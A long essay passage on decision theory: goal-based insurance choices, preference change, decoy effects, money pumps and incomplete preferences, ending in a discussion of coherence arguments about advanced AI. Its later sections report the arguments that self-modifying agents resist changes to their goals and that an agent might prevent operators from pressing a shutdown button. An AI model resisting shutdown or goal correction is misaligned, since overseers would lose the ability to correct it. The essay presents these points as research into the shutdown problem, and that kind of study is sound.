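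Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, offer a theory of how goals come and go. On their view, people often have no standing ranking of their options. The setting brings certain goals to mind and affects how much each one matters, and people then judge each plan by how well it serves those goals. One way to score a plan is

score of plan i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₙvₙ,

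where v is the value of a goal at the time and w measures how far the plan would achieve it, for example the probability of success. The formula looks like expected utility, except that the v's may change with the setting.

Krantz and Kunreuther use flight insurance as an example. At the rates they quote, $500,000 of cover for a single flight costs $25 to $50 at the airport, while a general accident policy with the same cover costs about $12 for a month. Travellers may still buy flight insurance for peace of mind, or to show that they care about their families. Krantz and Kunreuther expect far fewer people would buy it in a grocery store, where those goals are less likely to come to mind.

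Many homeowners buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it after several years without one. Most say that the chance of a flood and the damage it would do are about the same as before, so new information does not seem to explain the reversal. Krantz and Kunreuther suggest that the owners have become less anxious and feel more strongly that their premiums are wasted.

A simplified version of their example uses three goals: freedom from worry, feeling that the decision was justified, and avoiding ruin. Insurance removes the worry. It feels justified only if there is a flood, which has a 15% chance in any year, whereas going without feels justified in the other 85%. It also removes a 2% chance of ruin. The advantage of insuring is therefore

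v(no worry) − 0.7 × v(justified) + 0.02 × v(no ruin).

Suppose the three values are 10, 5 and 50 just after a flood. The advantage is 10 − 3.5 + 1 = 7.5, so she insures. If the value she places on freedom from worry later falls to 1, the advantage becomes 1 − 3.5 + 1 = −1.5 and she cancels. For a neighbour with the same values except 200 for avoiding ruin, the advantage is 1 − 3.5 + 4 = 1.5, so she keeps her policy, as Krantz and Kunreuther predict for people who care a lot about catastrophe.

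A single utility function could describe the owner who cancels if it scored pairs of state and option, with "insured while worried" scoring high and "insured while calm" scoring low. The danger, as with redescribing the last apple, is that such a function can fit almost anything. Three options have six possible rankings without ties. A fixed utility function over the options must use the same ranking in every state, but a function over pairs may use a different one in each. With four states, it allows 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 patterns, and we can't predict what someone will choose in one state from what she chooses in another. If the theorist can also infer the state from the choice, the function is compatible with any behaviour.

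The theory can again make some predictions if researchers measure the owner's state separately, for example by asking how worried she is, and allow only the values of her goals to vary. More worry about floods should then make her keener on sandbags and flood alarms as well as insurance, but should not affect how she insures her jewellery.

Even so, a function over pairs of state and option can't absorb everything that Krantz and Kunreuther's theory allows. They describe someone with three goals who compares three insurance plans:

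| Plan | Avoid catastrophic loss | Avoid regret over a modest loss | Keep the premium low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | OK | Poor |
| B | OK | Poor | Excellent |
| C | Poor | Excellent | OK |

If she picks the plan in each pair that does better on more goals, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If she picks the plan with the largest advantage on any single goal, she picks B over A, C over B and A over C. Her choices form a cycle under either rule, although her goals stay the same. The theorist could fit a utility function to these choices only by counting the pair on offer as part of her state, and then each menu would have its own ranking.

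Krantz and Kunreuther don't use expected utility to judge a person whose goals change between choices. They argue that the preferences the theory requires sometimes don't exist until she constructs them, and that several rules for choosing a plan may be reasonable.

### Consistent today, different tomorrow

A property owner who buys flood insurance and later cancels it may satisfy every axiom of expected utility on both days, because the axioms apply to preferences held at one time. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that decision theorists have mostly assumed stable preferences when studying rational choice. A student who prefers a physics course to a philosophy course in May and the philosophy course in June has changed her mind, but it is hard to see how she could hold both preferences at once.

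The axioms restrict which new preferences a person can adopt. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, Lane prefers listening to Bowie over Britney, and Britney over the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie and changes nothing else, her preferences form a cycle. She can avoid this by also ranking the Bee Gees above Britney, or Britney above Bowie. Transitivity allows either change, and it would also have allowed her to keep her old ranking.

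Money-pump arguments also assume that preferences stay fixed during the trades. If the professor who swapped contracts with the dean had changed her mind between swaps, she could have made the same trades with a transitive ranking each time. Changing her mind would have lost her money, but the loss would not show that her preferences were cyclic or that any of her rankings was irrational.

Any requirement of stability over time therefore needs a separate argument. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives one for artificial agents that can modify themselves. Such an agent judges a proposed change by its present goals. If a book-loving agent acquired the goal of burning books, its future actions would destroy what it now values, so it has reason to prevent the change. Omohundro allows three exceptions:

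- an agent whose goal refers to its own stored goals, such as wanting them to be set to zero;
- an agent that could save significant memory by deleting parts of its goals that it never expects to use;
- an agent that takes on a desire for revenge, and lets others know, in order to deter attacks.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that an intelligent system might switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. Switching would usually be a bad move by the system's present goals, so Omohundro's argument depends on the agent using those goals to judge its future.

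The argument gives an agent a reason to protect its goals, but it does not make a change of goals irrational. Once the book lover has become a book burner, by the same reasoning it should go on burning books. Some goals also need no protection. For example, someone who wants to eat whatever she fancies at the time has no reason to stop her tastes from changing.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers people who know that their values will change. His *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), which summarises his 2019 book of the same name, discusses someone who does not much want a child but expects to value being a parent if he adopts one. Pettigrew proposes that this person treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves and decide on behalf of them all. Future selves deserve some weight because they live with the decision, and past selves may deserve some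 if they made sacrifices for it. The person may therefore adopt even though he does not currently want to.

If every self weighted all the selves' values in the same way, their decisions would tend to agree. But Pettigrew allows the present self to give its own values a bit more weight, which can be enough to reverse a choice. Suppose an office worker's lunchtime self values fruit at 10 and chocolate at 6, while her afternoon self values them at 4 and 9. With equal weights, chocolate wins at both times, by 7.5 to 7. If each self gives its own values a weight of 0.6 and the other's 0.4, fruit wins at lunchtime by 7.6 to 7.2 and chocolate wins in the afternoon by 7.8 to 6.4. These sums assume that the two selves' values are on a common scale, which we can't establish from their separate choices.

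### Telling a new goal from a lapse

One way to tell whether someone has changed her goal or failed to follow it is to ask whether she endorses the choice on reflection. Krantz and Kunreuther suggest that buying flight insurance may be a poor decision if the traveller regrets it once she thinks about cheaper cover in a calmer setting. If she still thinks the peace of mind was worth the money, the purchase served a goal of hers, even if she thought of that goal only because she was at the airport.

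*Irrational* (2012) proposes a related test: a decision is irrational if it conflicts with a policy the person has already set for herself. By this test, eating cake would be irrational for a dieter but not for someone who has no such policy. The test needs to let people revise their policies, because a dieter who decides after careful thought that her diet is too strict has not lapsed when she next eats cake.

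Another test is whether people will bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted, and he did not want to act on the new desire. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger tested this with home grocery deliveries in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. Customers often changed their advance choices when the food arrived, and about half accepted an offer to commit to their original choices. Accepting suggests that a customer foresaw a change she did not endorse. Refusing is harder to interpret, because the customers who refused tended to be more inconsistent. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less aware of them.

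If someone's goal has changed, the new goal should also predict her choices. In the experiments by Frömer and colleagues, anyone who knew the instruction and a participant's ratings could predict most of her picks, which would not be possible if the picks were random errors. But a lapse of self-control can be predictable too. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn used two questions with real payoffs to measure how strongly people favoured immediate rewards, and the answers strongly predicted the food they chose. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of self-control problems. The same correlation would appear if some people cared more about the present and saw nothing wrong with that, so prediction has to be combined with one of the other tests.

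For the Amsterdam employees, researchers could offer a binding choice a week ahead and later ask which snack each person thought she should have taken. The same employee may stand by the fruit just after lunch and by the chocolate late in the afternoon, so researchers would need to ask at both times. If her answers differed, reflection would not settle which goal was really hers.

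## Can a trader exploit someone swayed by decoys?

A trader may be able to charge a person for making conflicting choices, even if she stands by both of them. A decoy seems well suited to this because the trader can add it to her options and then remove it.

This invented example uses two of Wedell's gambles: A, an 83% chance of $12, and B, a 67% chance of $15. Suppose a woman picks B when only A and B are on offer, but picks A when its decoy, a 78% chance of $10, is also available. In both cases, she would pay more than a cent to get the gamble she prefers. She starts out owning B.

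1. The trader puts A and its decoy on the table and offers her either one for B plus a cent. She pays the cent and takes A.
2. The trader removes the decoy and offers her B in exchange for A plus a cent. She pays again.

She now has B back and is two cents poorer, and the trader can bring out the decoy again.

The second step should fail with anyone who had a good reason to be swayed. The diner reassured by frog legs on the menu, for example, would keep his steak even if the frog legs sold out. Someone who is bad at arithmetic may treat the decoy as evidence that A is the better gamble. If she remembers it, she should still favour A once the decoy is gone. She loses the second cent only if she forgets what she learned or was responding merely to the decoy's presence.

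If the woman knows what the trader plans and how she will react, she will refuse the first trade. She can see that if she takes A now, she will later pay to get B back, so she is choosing between keeping B and having B with two cents less. The decoy may change how she compares A with B, but it gives her no reason to prefer having less money.

### A pump that works despite foresight

Foresight also protects the professor from the simple money pump. She prefers the full post to the associate post, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. If she knows the dean's plan, she will swap the full post for the assistant post and then stop, because the next swap would lead her back to the full post with less money.

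Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, avoids this problem by making the trader persistent. Over three rounds, the trader repeats any offer she refuses. She knows she will accept whatever he offers last, so refusing earlier would only leave her one step behind in the cycle, with a post she likes less. She therefore accepts every offer and ends up where she started, but with less money.

That reasoning has a weak point. It assumes that the professor would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the assumption by using decisions in which each choice that foresight recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson calls his version the Upfront Money Pump. The professor holds the full post, and the dean makes up to three offers:

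| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to end the talks | Full post, less $20 | Offer 2 |
| 2. Swap the full post for the associate one | Associate post | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the full post for the assistant one | Assistant post | Full post, at no cost |

She works backwards from the last offer.

- At offer 3 she would accept, because she prefers the assistant post to the full one.
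- At offer 2, refusing would therefore get her the assistant post. She prefers the associate post, so she would accept.
- At offer 1, refusing would therefore get her the associate post. She prefers the full post even with $20 less, so she pays.

She has paid $20 for a post she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which she pays more than $1,000,000, provided that small payments never change her preferences.

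The argument depends on several assumptions. The professor's preferences stay fixed. She knows about all three offers from the start, so the dean is not exploiting her ignorance. The rationality of each choice depends only on the outcomes she can still reach, not on offers she has already turned down. She also trusts her future self to choose rationally, at least if she has made no irrational choice so far.

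One objection is that paying the $20 is sensible, since she can't make her later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson accepts that this first choice seems rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they prevent her from carrying out the plan that costs nothing.

### Does a similar pump work with decoys?

The woman swayed by the decoy need not have circular preferences. Comparing two gambles at a time, she may prefer B to A, A to the decoy, and B to the decoy, a transitive ranking. Her choices conflict with this ranking only when all three are on offer. Rabinowicz notes that an option worth choosing from three need not be worth choosing from two, so her ranking of pairs does not determine what she should choose from all three. The Upfront Money Pump exploits a cycle in pairwise preferences, which her ranking does not contain.

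Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, discuss people who care whether they know the odds, which is closer to the case of someone swayed by decoys. For example, a patient may prefer a treatment with a known 50% success rate to either of two untested ones, although she knows that exactly one of those two would cure her. Elga and Gustafsson prove that, on fairly weak assumptions, someone like this can foresee a reversal in her preferences. She prefers some option X to another option Y now, but she will like Y at least as much as X once she learns whether a certain fact is true, whichever way it turns out.

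A trader can charge her for this. In a simplified version, she holds X but would strictly prefer Y after learning the fact. She can pay a small fee to commit to X now, or wait, learn the fact and then choose between X and Y. She expects to choose Y if she waits, and she would now rather pay the fee and keep X than end up with Y, so she pays. She could have kept X for free by waiting and then refusing Y.

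A trader could adapt the same scheme to the decoy, though this example is also invented. The woman holds B and can pay a cent to leave with it. If she stays, the trader will put A and its decoy on the table and let her swap B for either at no charge. She expects that she would then take A. But before the decoy appears, she prefers B less a cent to A, so she pays to leave, even though she could have stayed and kept B for free.

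Whether this works depends on which options count as her menu at the start. If the menu contains only the two results she expects, A and B less a cent, she pays. But she knows that the decoy is coming and that she could choose it. If knowing this is enough to sway her, she already prefers A, so she waits and swaps B for A without paying.

Gustafsson's assumption that only reachable outcomes matter does not decide between these possibilities, because the decoy is reachable. Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't either, because it applies to people who learn a fact, not people who see a longer menu. So it seems to be an open question whether a money pump must work against a decoy-swayed person with full foresight.

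*On money pumps* (2001) gives some reason to doubt that a trader can exploit someone swayed by decoys. It proves that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can also be what the paper calls maximally opportunist, so the invulnerability need not come from turning down every offer. Deriving a single consistent ranking requires two further conditions.

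### Trading against people in the laboratory

Experimenters have tried to exploit choice–pricing reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) explains how the trade works. Suppose a woman chooses a safer bet over a riskier one but prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5.

1. She has $2 and buys the riskier bet for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt.
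2. She swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers.
3. She sells the safer bet for $3.

She now has no bet and no money, so she has lost $2, the difference between her two prices. At the average prices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, someone who preferred the safer bet could lose £9.45 in one round.

Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles and found only four studies that tested whether such reversals cost people money. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was the earliest. Trading against participants reduced the average loss per reversal by 39% but did not make reversals less frequent, though they were already uncommon. Participants may have moved their two prices closer together without putting them in the right order.

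Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found a much larger change. With trading limited to two transactions, reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three. In a 2003 study by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that after three rounds only 2 of 54 participants still reversed.

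These results do not show how easily a trader could find willing customers, because Chu and Chu forced inconsistent participants to make the losing trades, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) note in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Participants changed the answers that had just lost them money and, more interestingly, also gave consistent answers about new bets. In the 2003 study, this learning extended to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In the 2007 study by Cherry and Shogren, hypothetical examples of money pumps had a similar effect, so explaining the problem may be enough, without anyone losing money.

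People may not learn to avoid these reversals in ordinary markets. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody traded against individual inconsistencies. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank, but their choice–pricing reversals did not become less common. Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals did become less common over repeated auctions, but Loomes and colleagues point out that participants may just have moved their prices towards earlier market prices. In those auctions, this would have lowered the price of the riskier bet most, even if nobody had learned what the bets were worth to them.

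Loomes and colleagues add that, outside the laboratory, people usually encounter overt money pumps only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent.

### How much a decoy could cost

Much less is known about how much menu effects harm people. Arkes and colleagues found 200 publications on menu independence and regularity, and none showed that a violation had left anyone worse off. In 107 articles on money pumps, they found no case of a trader repeatedly exploiting someone with circular preferences. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of harmful inconsistency and received ten suggestions, of which they thought only one needed a closer look.

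Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of harm does not show that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure, or found none and been unable to publish the result. But Arkes and colleagues also cite a study of more than 800 people in which those who violated expected-utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk. Average earnings are an imperfect test of expected-utility theory, because the theory allows a cautious person to accept lower average earnings in return for safety.

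A decoy can cost a buyer money even without a cycle of trades. *A monetary measure of the strength and robustness of the attraction effect* reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled what the options were worth to participants. People still preferred the target until it was 8% more expensive than the competitor. A shop could use this to sell one overpriced item without ever buying it back. Thinking ahead to later offers would not help the shopper, because there would be none. Taking more time over the choice might help, as it did for many of Gaudeul and Crosetto's petrol buyers.

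The size of the decoy's effect also limits how much a trader can take from her in each round of the two-step trade. Suppose a decoy raises the value of A relative to B by 80 cents, which is 8% of $10. If the woman values B at 30 cents more than A without the decoy, she values A at 50 cents more than B with it. The trader can charge her almost 50 cents for the first swap and almost 30 for the second, or almost 80 in total. If B starts 70 cents ahead, he can charge almost 10 cents and then almost 70, for the same total. If B starts more than 80 cents ahead, she never swaps B for A, so he gets nothing.

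Someone swayed only between nearly equal options can therefore lose only a little on each trade. Farmer and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people are like this, since the decoy effect weakened as the difference in value between the gambles grew. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports that decoys affect stated prices less than they affect choices. If that result carries over to trades, having to pay may weaken the effect further. Small losses can still add up. At two cents a round, the woman would lose $20 over a thousand rounds, but she would stop long before then if she learned as quickly as Chu and Chu's participants.

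### Forecast of loss or sign of conflict

A money pump can be read as a forecast that an inconsistent person will lose money. Its accuracy depends on whom she deals with, what they know about her and how quickly she learns. The experiments suggest that open exploitation would not last long. They give some support to the claim that agents become more consistent under pressure, but only where someone makes the inconsistency expensive or points it out. The reversals persisted in the markets that Loomes and colleagues studied, where nobody did either.

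Gustafsson's argument requires only that a money pump be possible, because in his view whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. He says the argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis making a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis observed that few people offer such bets and that anyone can refuse them. He thought the problem was that a person open to such a loss has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

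On this reading, the size of the loss is irrelevant. The woman thinks swapping B for A is worth more than a cent when she can see the decoy, and thinks swapping back is worth more than a cent when she can't. These opinions contradict each other only if swapping B for A is the same trade whether or not she can see the decoy.

The polite dinner guest shows why this condition matters. Suppose she pays a cent to take one of two apples. The host then removes the other apple, and she pays a cent to put hers back rather than keep the last one. Like the woman swayed by the decoy, she has lost two cents and gained nothing. But taking an apple while leaving one for others is a different act from keeping the last apple, so she has not valued the same transaction in two ways. The woman swayed by the decoy can't defend her choices this way if she agrees that the decoy makes no difference to what A and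 B are worth to her. In that case, her evaluations conflict even if she never meets a trader.

Levy doubts that the conflict behind a money pump always prevents someone from choosing well. In an earlier paper, Gustafsson had argued that a person with circular preferences is in trouble even without a trader, because whatever she picks from the full set, she prefers something else in it. Levy replies that preferences between two options need not carry over to a choice among three. The traveller with circular preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering may happily choose Rome when all three are available. The woman swayed by decoys can also make a satisfactory choice from either menu. Her problem, if she has one, is that she can't give a reason for choosing differently from the two menus.

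Rabinowicz also denies that exploitability alone proves irrationality. Someone with good evidence that a future brainwashing will make her too sceptical about some claim should not let that future opinion determine what she believes now. A bookmaker who offered her bets before and after the brainwashing could then guarantee that she lost money, even though her present beliefs were well founded. Rabinowicz concludes that we should judge attitudes by their grounds as well as their consequences. If the woman who made the swaps favoured A because she had learned something from the decoy, she had grounds for the first swap but should have refused the second.

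## Options that cannot be ranked: incomplete preferences and the dispute over coherence theorems

The woman swayed by decoys contradicts herself only if she ranks the two gambles. She may instead have a preferential gap between them, which the completeness axiom does not allow. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

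### The egg and the album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) illustrates a preferential gap with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman prefers neither to the other. To test whether she is indifferent between them, we add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar, just as she would prefer whichever of two pots of ten dollar bills had a dollar added to it. If she still prefers neither, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

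No utility function can describe her preferences. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so it must have a higher score. But if no preference means equal scores, the album must have the same score as both, which is impossible.

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so a person can have a preference between options she has never thought about, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the answer. On this view, the woman has a gap only if comparing the egg with the album would leave her without a ranking. If she has to choose, she can pick one arbitrarily and still have the gap.

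Some people seem to have incomplete preferences. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which models with incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants. The analysis separated indecision from indifference, and indifference accounted for up to 19% of comparisons on average.

### A decoy that breaks the tie

Gerasimou (2015), in *Partially Dominant Choice*, shows how someone with fixed preferences and a gap could produce the decoy effect. In his model, a person follows two rules:

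1. If she has no preference between any of the options on the menu, she may take any of them.
2. Otherwise, she takes an option that she prefers to at least one other, provided that she prefers nothing on the menu to it.

The woman may take either the egg or the album when offered both. Suppose we add a scratched egg, which she likes less than the perfect egg but cannot rank against the album. She then takes the perfect egg, because it is the only option she prefers to another one on offer. If we add a torn album instead, she takes the good album. She never rejects an option she prefers to the one she takes. The model also fits Wedell's finding that a control decoy worse than both main gambles favoured neither.

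For preference gaps to explain Simonson's shredder result, roughly 30% of shoppers would need to have a gap between A and B. This assumes that these shoppers choose at random when there is no decoy and always take B when its decoy is present. B's share would then rise by half the proportion of shoppers with a gap, and it actually rose by about 15 percentage points. About 64% of all shoppers would prefer A, and 6% would prefer B.

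In this model, the woman's choices can violate the usual consistency conditions even though her preferences stay the same. Adding the scratched egg makes the album unacceptable while the perfect egg remains acceptable, which violates the condition on ties. Menu independence can also fail. If the menu contains the perfect egg, the good album and both damaged versions, she may take the perfect egg. If the scratched egg is then removed, the perfect egg is no longer better than anything else on the menu, so she has to take the good album.

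Gerasimou predicts that a decoy will not sway anyone who clearly prefers one of the two main options. This fits the finding that the effect fades as the difference in value grows, but explanations based on noisy calculation fit it too. A better test would be to improve the competitor slightly, which should weaken the decoy effect if people are nearly indifferent but make no difference if their preferences have a gap. Gaps are also unlikely to explain why Gaudeul and Crosetto's petrol buyers were swayed in the first few seconds, since they only had to find the lowest price per litre.

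### An evening with two motives

A gap may come from competing motives. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes a person with an introverted side and an extroverted side who is deciding how to spend an evening. The post gives no numbers, so these are invented:

| Evening | Value to the introverted side | Value to the extroverted side |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 10 | 0 |
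| Walk with a friend | 6 | 6 |
| Dinner party | 0 | 10 |

Suppose she rescales each side's values so that the side's best option on the menu scores 1 and its worst scores 0. She then picks the option whose lower score is highest.

- With all three options available, the walk gives each side 0.6, while staying home or going to the party leaves one side with 0. She goes for the walk.
- If she can't stay home, the walk is the best option for the introverted side and the worst for the extroverted side, and the party is the reverse. Both options leave one side with 0, so they tie. If she always gives the extroverted side a little extra weight when there is a tie, she goes to the party.

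She switched from the walk to the party because she lost an option she did not want, which violates menu independence. Neither side's values changed.

Her method is a simple version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for bargaining between two sides, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The full rule also allows the sides to agree on a lottery. Without the option of staying home, it would settle the choice between the walk and the party by a coin toss if the two sides had equal weight, and giving the extroverted side more weight would make the party more likely.

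The same method can produce a decoy effect. Suppose she can choose the walk, the party or a walk in the rain. The walk in the rain is worth 5 to the introverted side and 4 to the extroverted side. After rescaling, the ordinary walk is worth 1 to the introverted side and one third to the extroverted side. The party is still worth 0 to the introverted side, so she takes the ordinary walk.

Gerasimou discusses a related model by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz, in which a person has two complete rankings. For each option, the person counts how many others it beats on each ranking, then chooses the option whose lower count is highest. This model predicts both the compromise effect and the decoy effect, whereas Gerasimou's allows the compromise effect without predicting it. But de Clippel and Eliaz's model sometimes allows a person to choose an option that is worse than another on both rankings.

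Whether the switch from walk to party is a mistake depends on why she rescales the values. Between two people, rescaling could be fair, because the walk is a compromise when staying home is possible, but when it is not, choosing the walk gives the introvert her way completely. It is less clear that a person has to be fair to her own motives. If her two sides' values were on a common scale, she could add them up, and the walk would beat the party by 12 to 10 on either menu. The switch is easier to defend if she has no such scale.

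### The coherence argument about artificial agents

Preferential gaps are also central to a dispute about advanced AI. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety have argued that such systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. EJT sets out the argument like this:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
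2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, it will be possible to represent them as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Coherence arguments claim that agents must maximize expected utility to be sure of avoiding dominated strategies. People who accept this argument often add that expected utility maximizers are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

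EJT argues that no theorem supports the first premise. He goes through the results that people have cited for it:

| Result | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break certain rules of probability expose an agent to a guaranteed loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
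| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro's 2007 paper tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. EJT objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated preferences without cycles as if they had to form a full ranking. The woman with the egg and the album, for example, has no cycle in her preferences, but she neither prefers one item to the other nor considers them equally good.

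The complete class theorem connects domination with expected utility only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. It is therefore crucial whether anything pushes agents towards completeness. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

### A money pump for gaps

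Suppose the woman owns the egg (A). A trader offers her the album (B) for it, and will then offer to swap the album for the egg less a dollar (A−). She has no preference between the two items in either swap, so she may accept both. She would then have the egg but be a dollar poorer than if she had never traded.

EJT recommends preventing this by never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, this policy rules out taking the egg less a dollar, so she keeps the album. Keeping it does not go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg less a dollar to the album.

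The same reasoning works for longer series of offers if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own choices. If going on could only bring her things worse than what she has, she would stop. So if she goes on, she can still reach something that is no worse than what she gave up, and the policy allows her to take it. She cannot prefer a forbidden option to this one, because every forbidden option is worse than something she gave up and so, by transitivity, anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden.

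Gustafsson agrees that the two swaps do not force her to lose anything. He thinks she should refuse the first swap as a precaution, since it cannot bring her anything she prefers to the egg and might bring her something worse. But he designs another pump to exploit an agent who takes such precautions. With the egg and the album, it works like this:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
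| 1 | Egg, less $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, less $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, less $1 | Egg, at no cost |

She works backwards from the last offer.

- At offer 4 she might choose either option, because she cannot rank them.
- At offer 3, refusing might leave her with the album less a dollar and could not bring her anything she prefers to the album. As a precaution, she would accept.
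- At offer 2 she would be choosing between the egg less two dollars and the album, so again she might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave her with the egg less two dollars and could not bring her anything she prefers to the egg less one dollar. As a precaution, she pays the dollar.

She could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers. EJT's policy also prevents this loss. If she refuses the album at offer 3, she cannot take the album less a dollar at offer 4, so she keeps the egg. If she refuses the egg less one dollar at offer 1, she cannot take the egg less two dollars at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to the egg or the album at no cost, so she has no reason to pay.

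Gustafsson's argument again relies on his assumption that only the outcomes an agent can still reach matter. After the first swap in the simpler pump, the egg is gone, so he regards it as a sunk cost. He concludes that the agent would not be irrational to take the egg less a dollar, even if she were certain she would keep the album.

This leaves her free to follow the policy. She has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so she needs some other way to choose, and she can reasonably use her past choices. A prediction about advanced agents requires only that they can follow the policy without loss, not that it would be irrational to do otherwise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that the policy casts doubt on Gustafsson's assumption, and so on whether rationality requires completeness.

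*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalizes the policy by building on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option it likes less than another available one, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker, under which the agent avoids any remaining plan that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

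Petersen proves that, even under uncertainty, an agent following the full rule never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The tie-breaker is essential because an agent that predicts its own later choices but uses only Bradley's rule can still end up with something worse than it could have had.

### Does the policy fill the gaps?

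After giving up the egg, the woman will reliably choose the album over the egg minus a dollar. If a preference is just a disposition to choose reliably, she has acquired a new preference. After enough offers, she might fill all the gaps in her preferences and act like someone who maximises a utility function.

Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent may choose from what it happens to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay and water might set off towards the hay. Anyone watching could then predict where it will end up, but at the start it could just as well have gone to the water.

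The reply does not cover offers that the agent had never considered, so Petersen proves a limit for some of those cases. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as eggs and albums, each offered with various sums of money. The agent can rank any two options in the same class, but no two from different classes. However many unforeseen offers arrive, its choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. In this example, the agent could still choose freely between the best egg option and the best album option. If the new offers contain no new options, the agent fills no gaps in its preferences.

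Whether this is enough depends on what the gaps are for. EJT hopes to use them to solve the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. If the agent were indifferent about whether the button is pressed, a small advantage either way would give it a reason to interfere. With a gap, the agent could still have no preference after a small advantage is added, just as the extra dollar does not settle the choice between the egg and the album.

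A comment on Petersen's post objects that an agent following the rule would choose a plan when someone switched it on, and then act as if its preferences were complete. If it happened to choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, the agent might prevent its operators from pressing it. A proof that its first choice was arbitrary would help the operators little, because they need to know how the agent will behave after choosing a plan.

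### Would an agent do better without gaps?

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable. He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such an agent can do better by its own standards if it completes its preferences. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with each able to veto any swap:

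| Topping | Value to David Lorell | Value to John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
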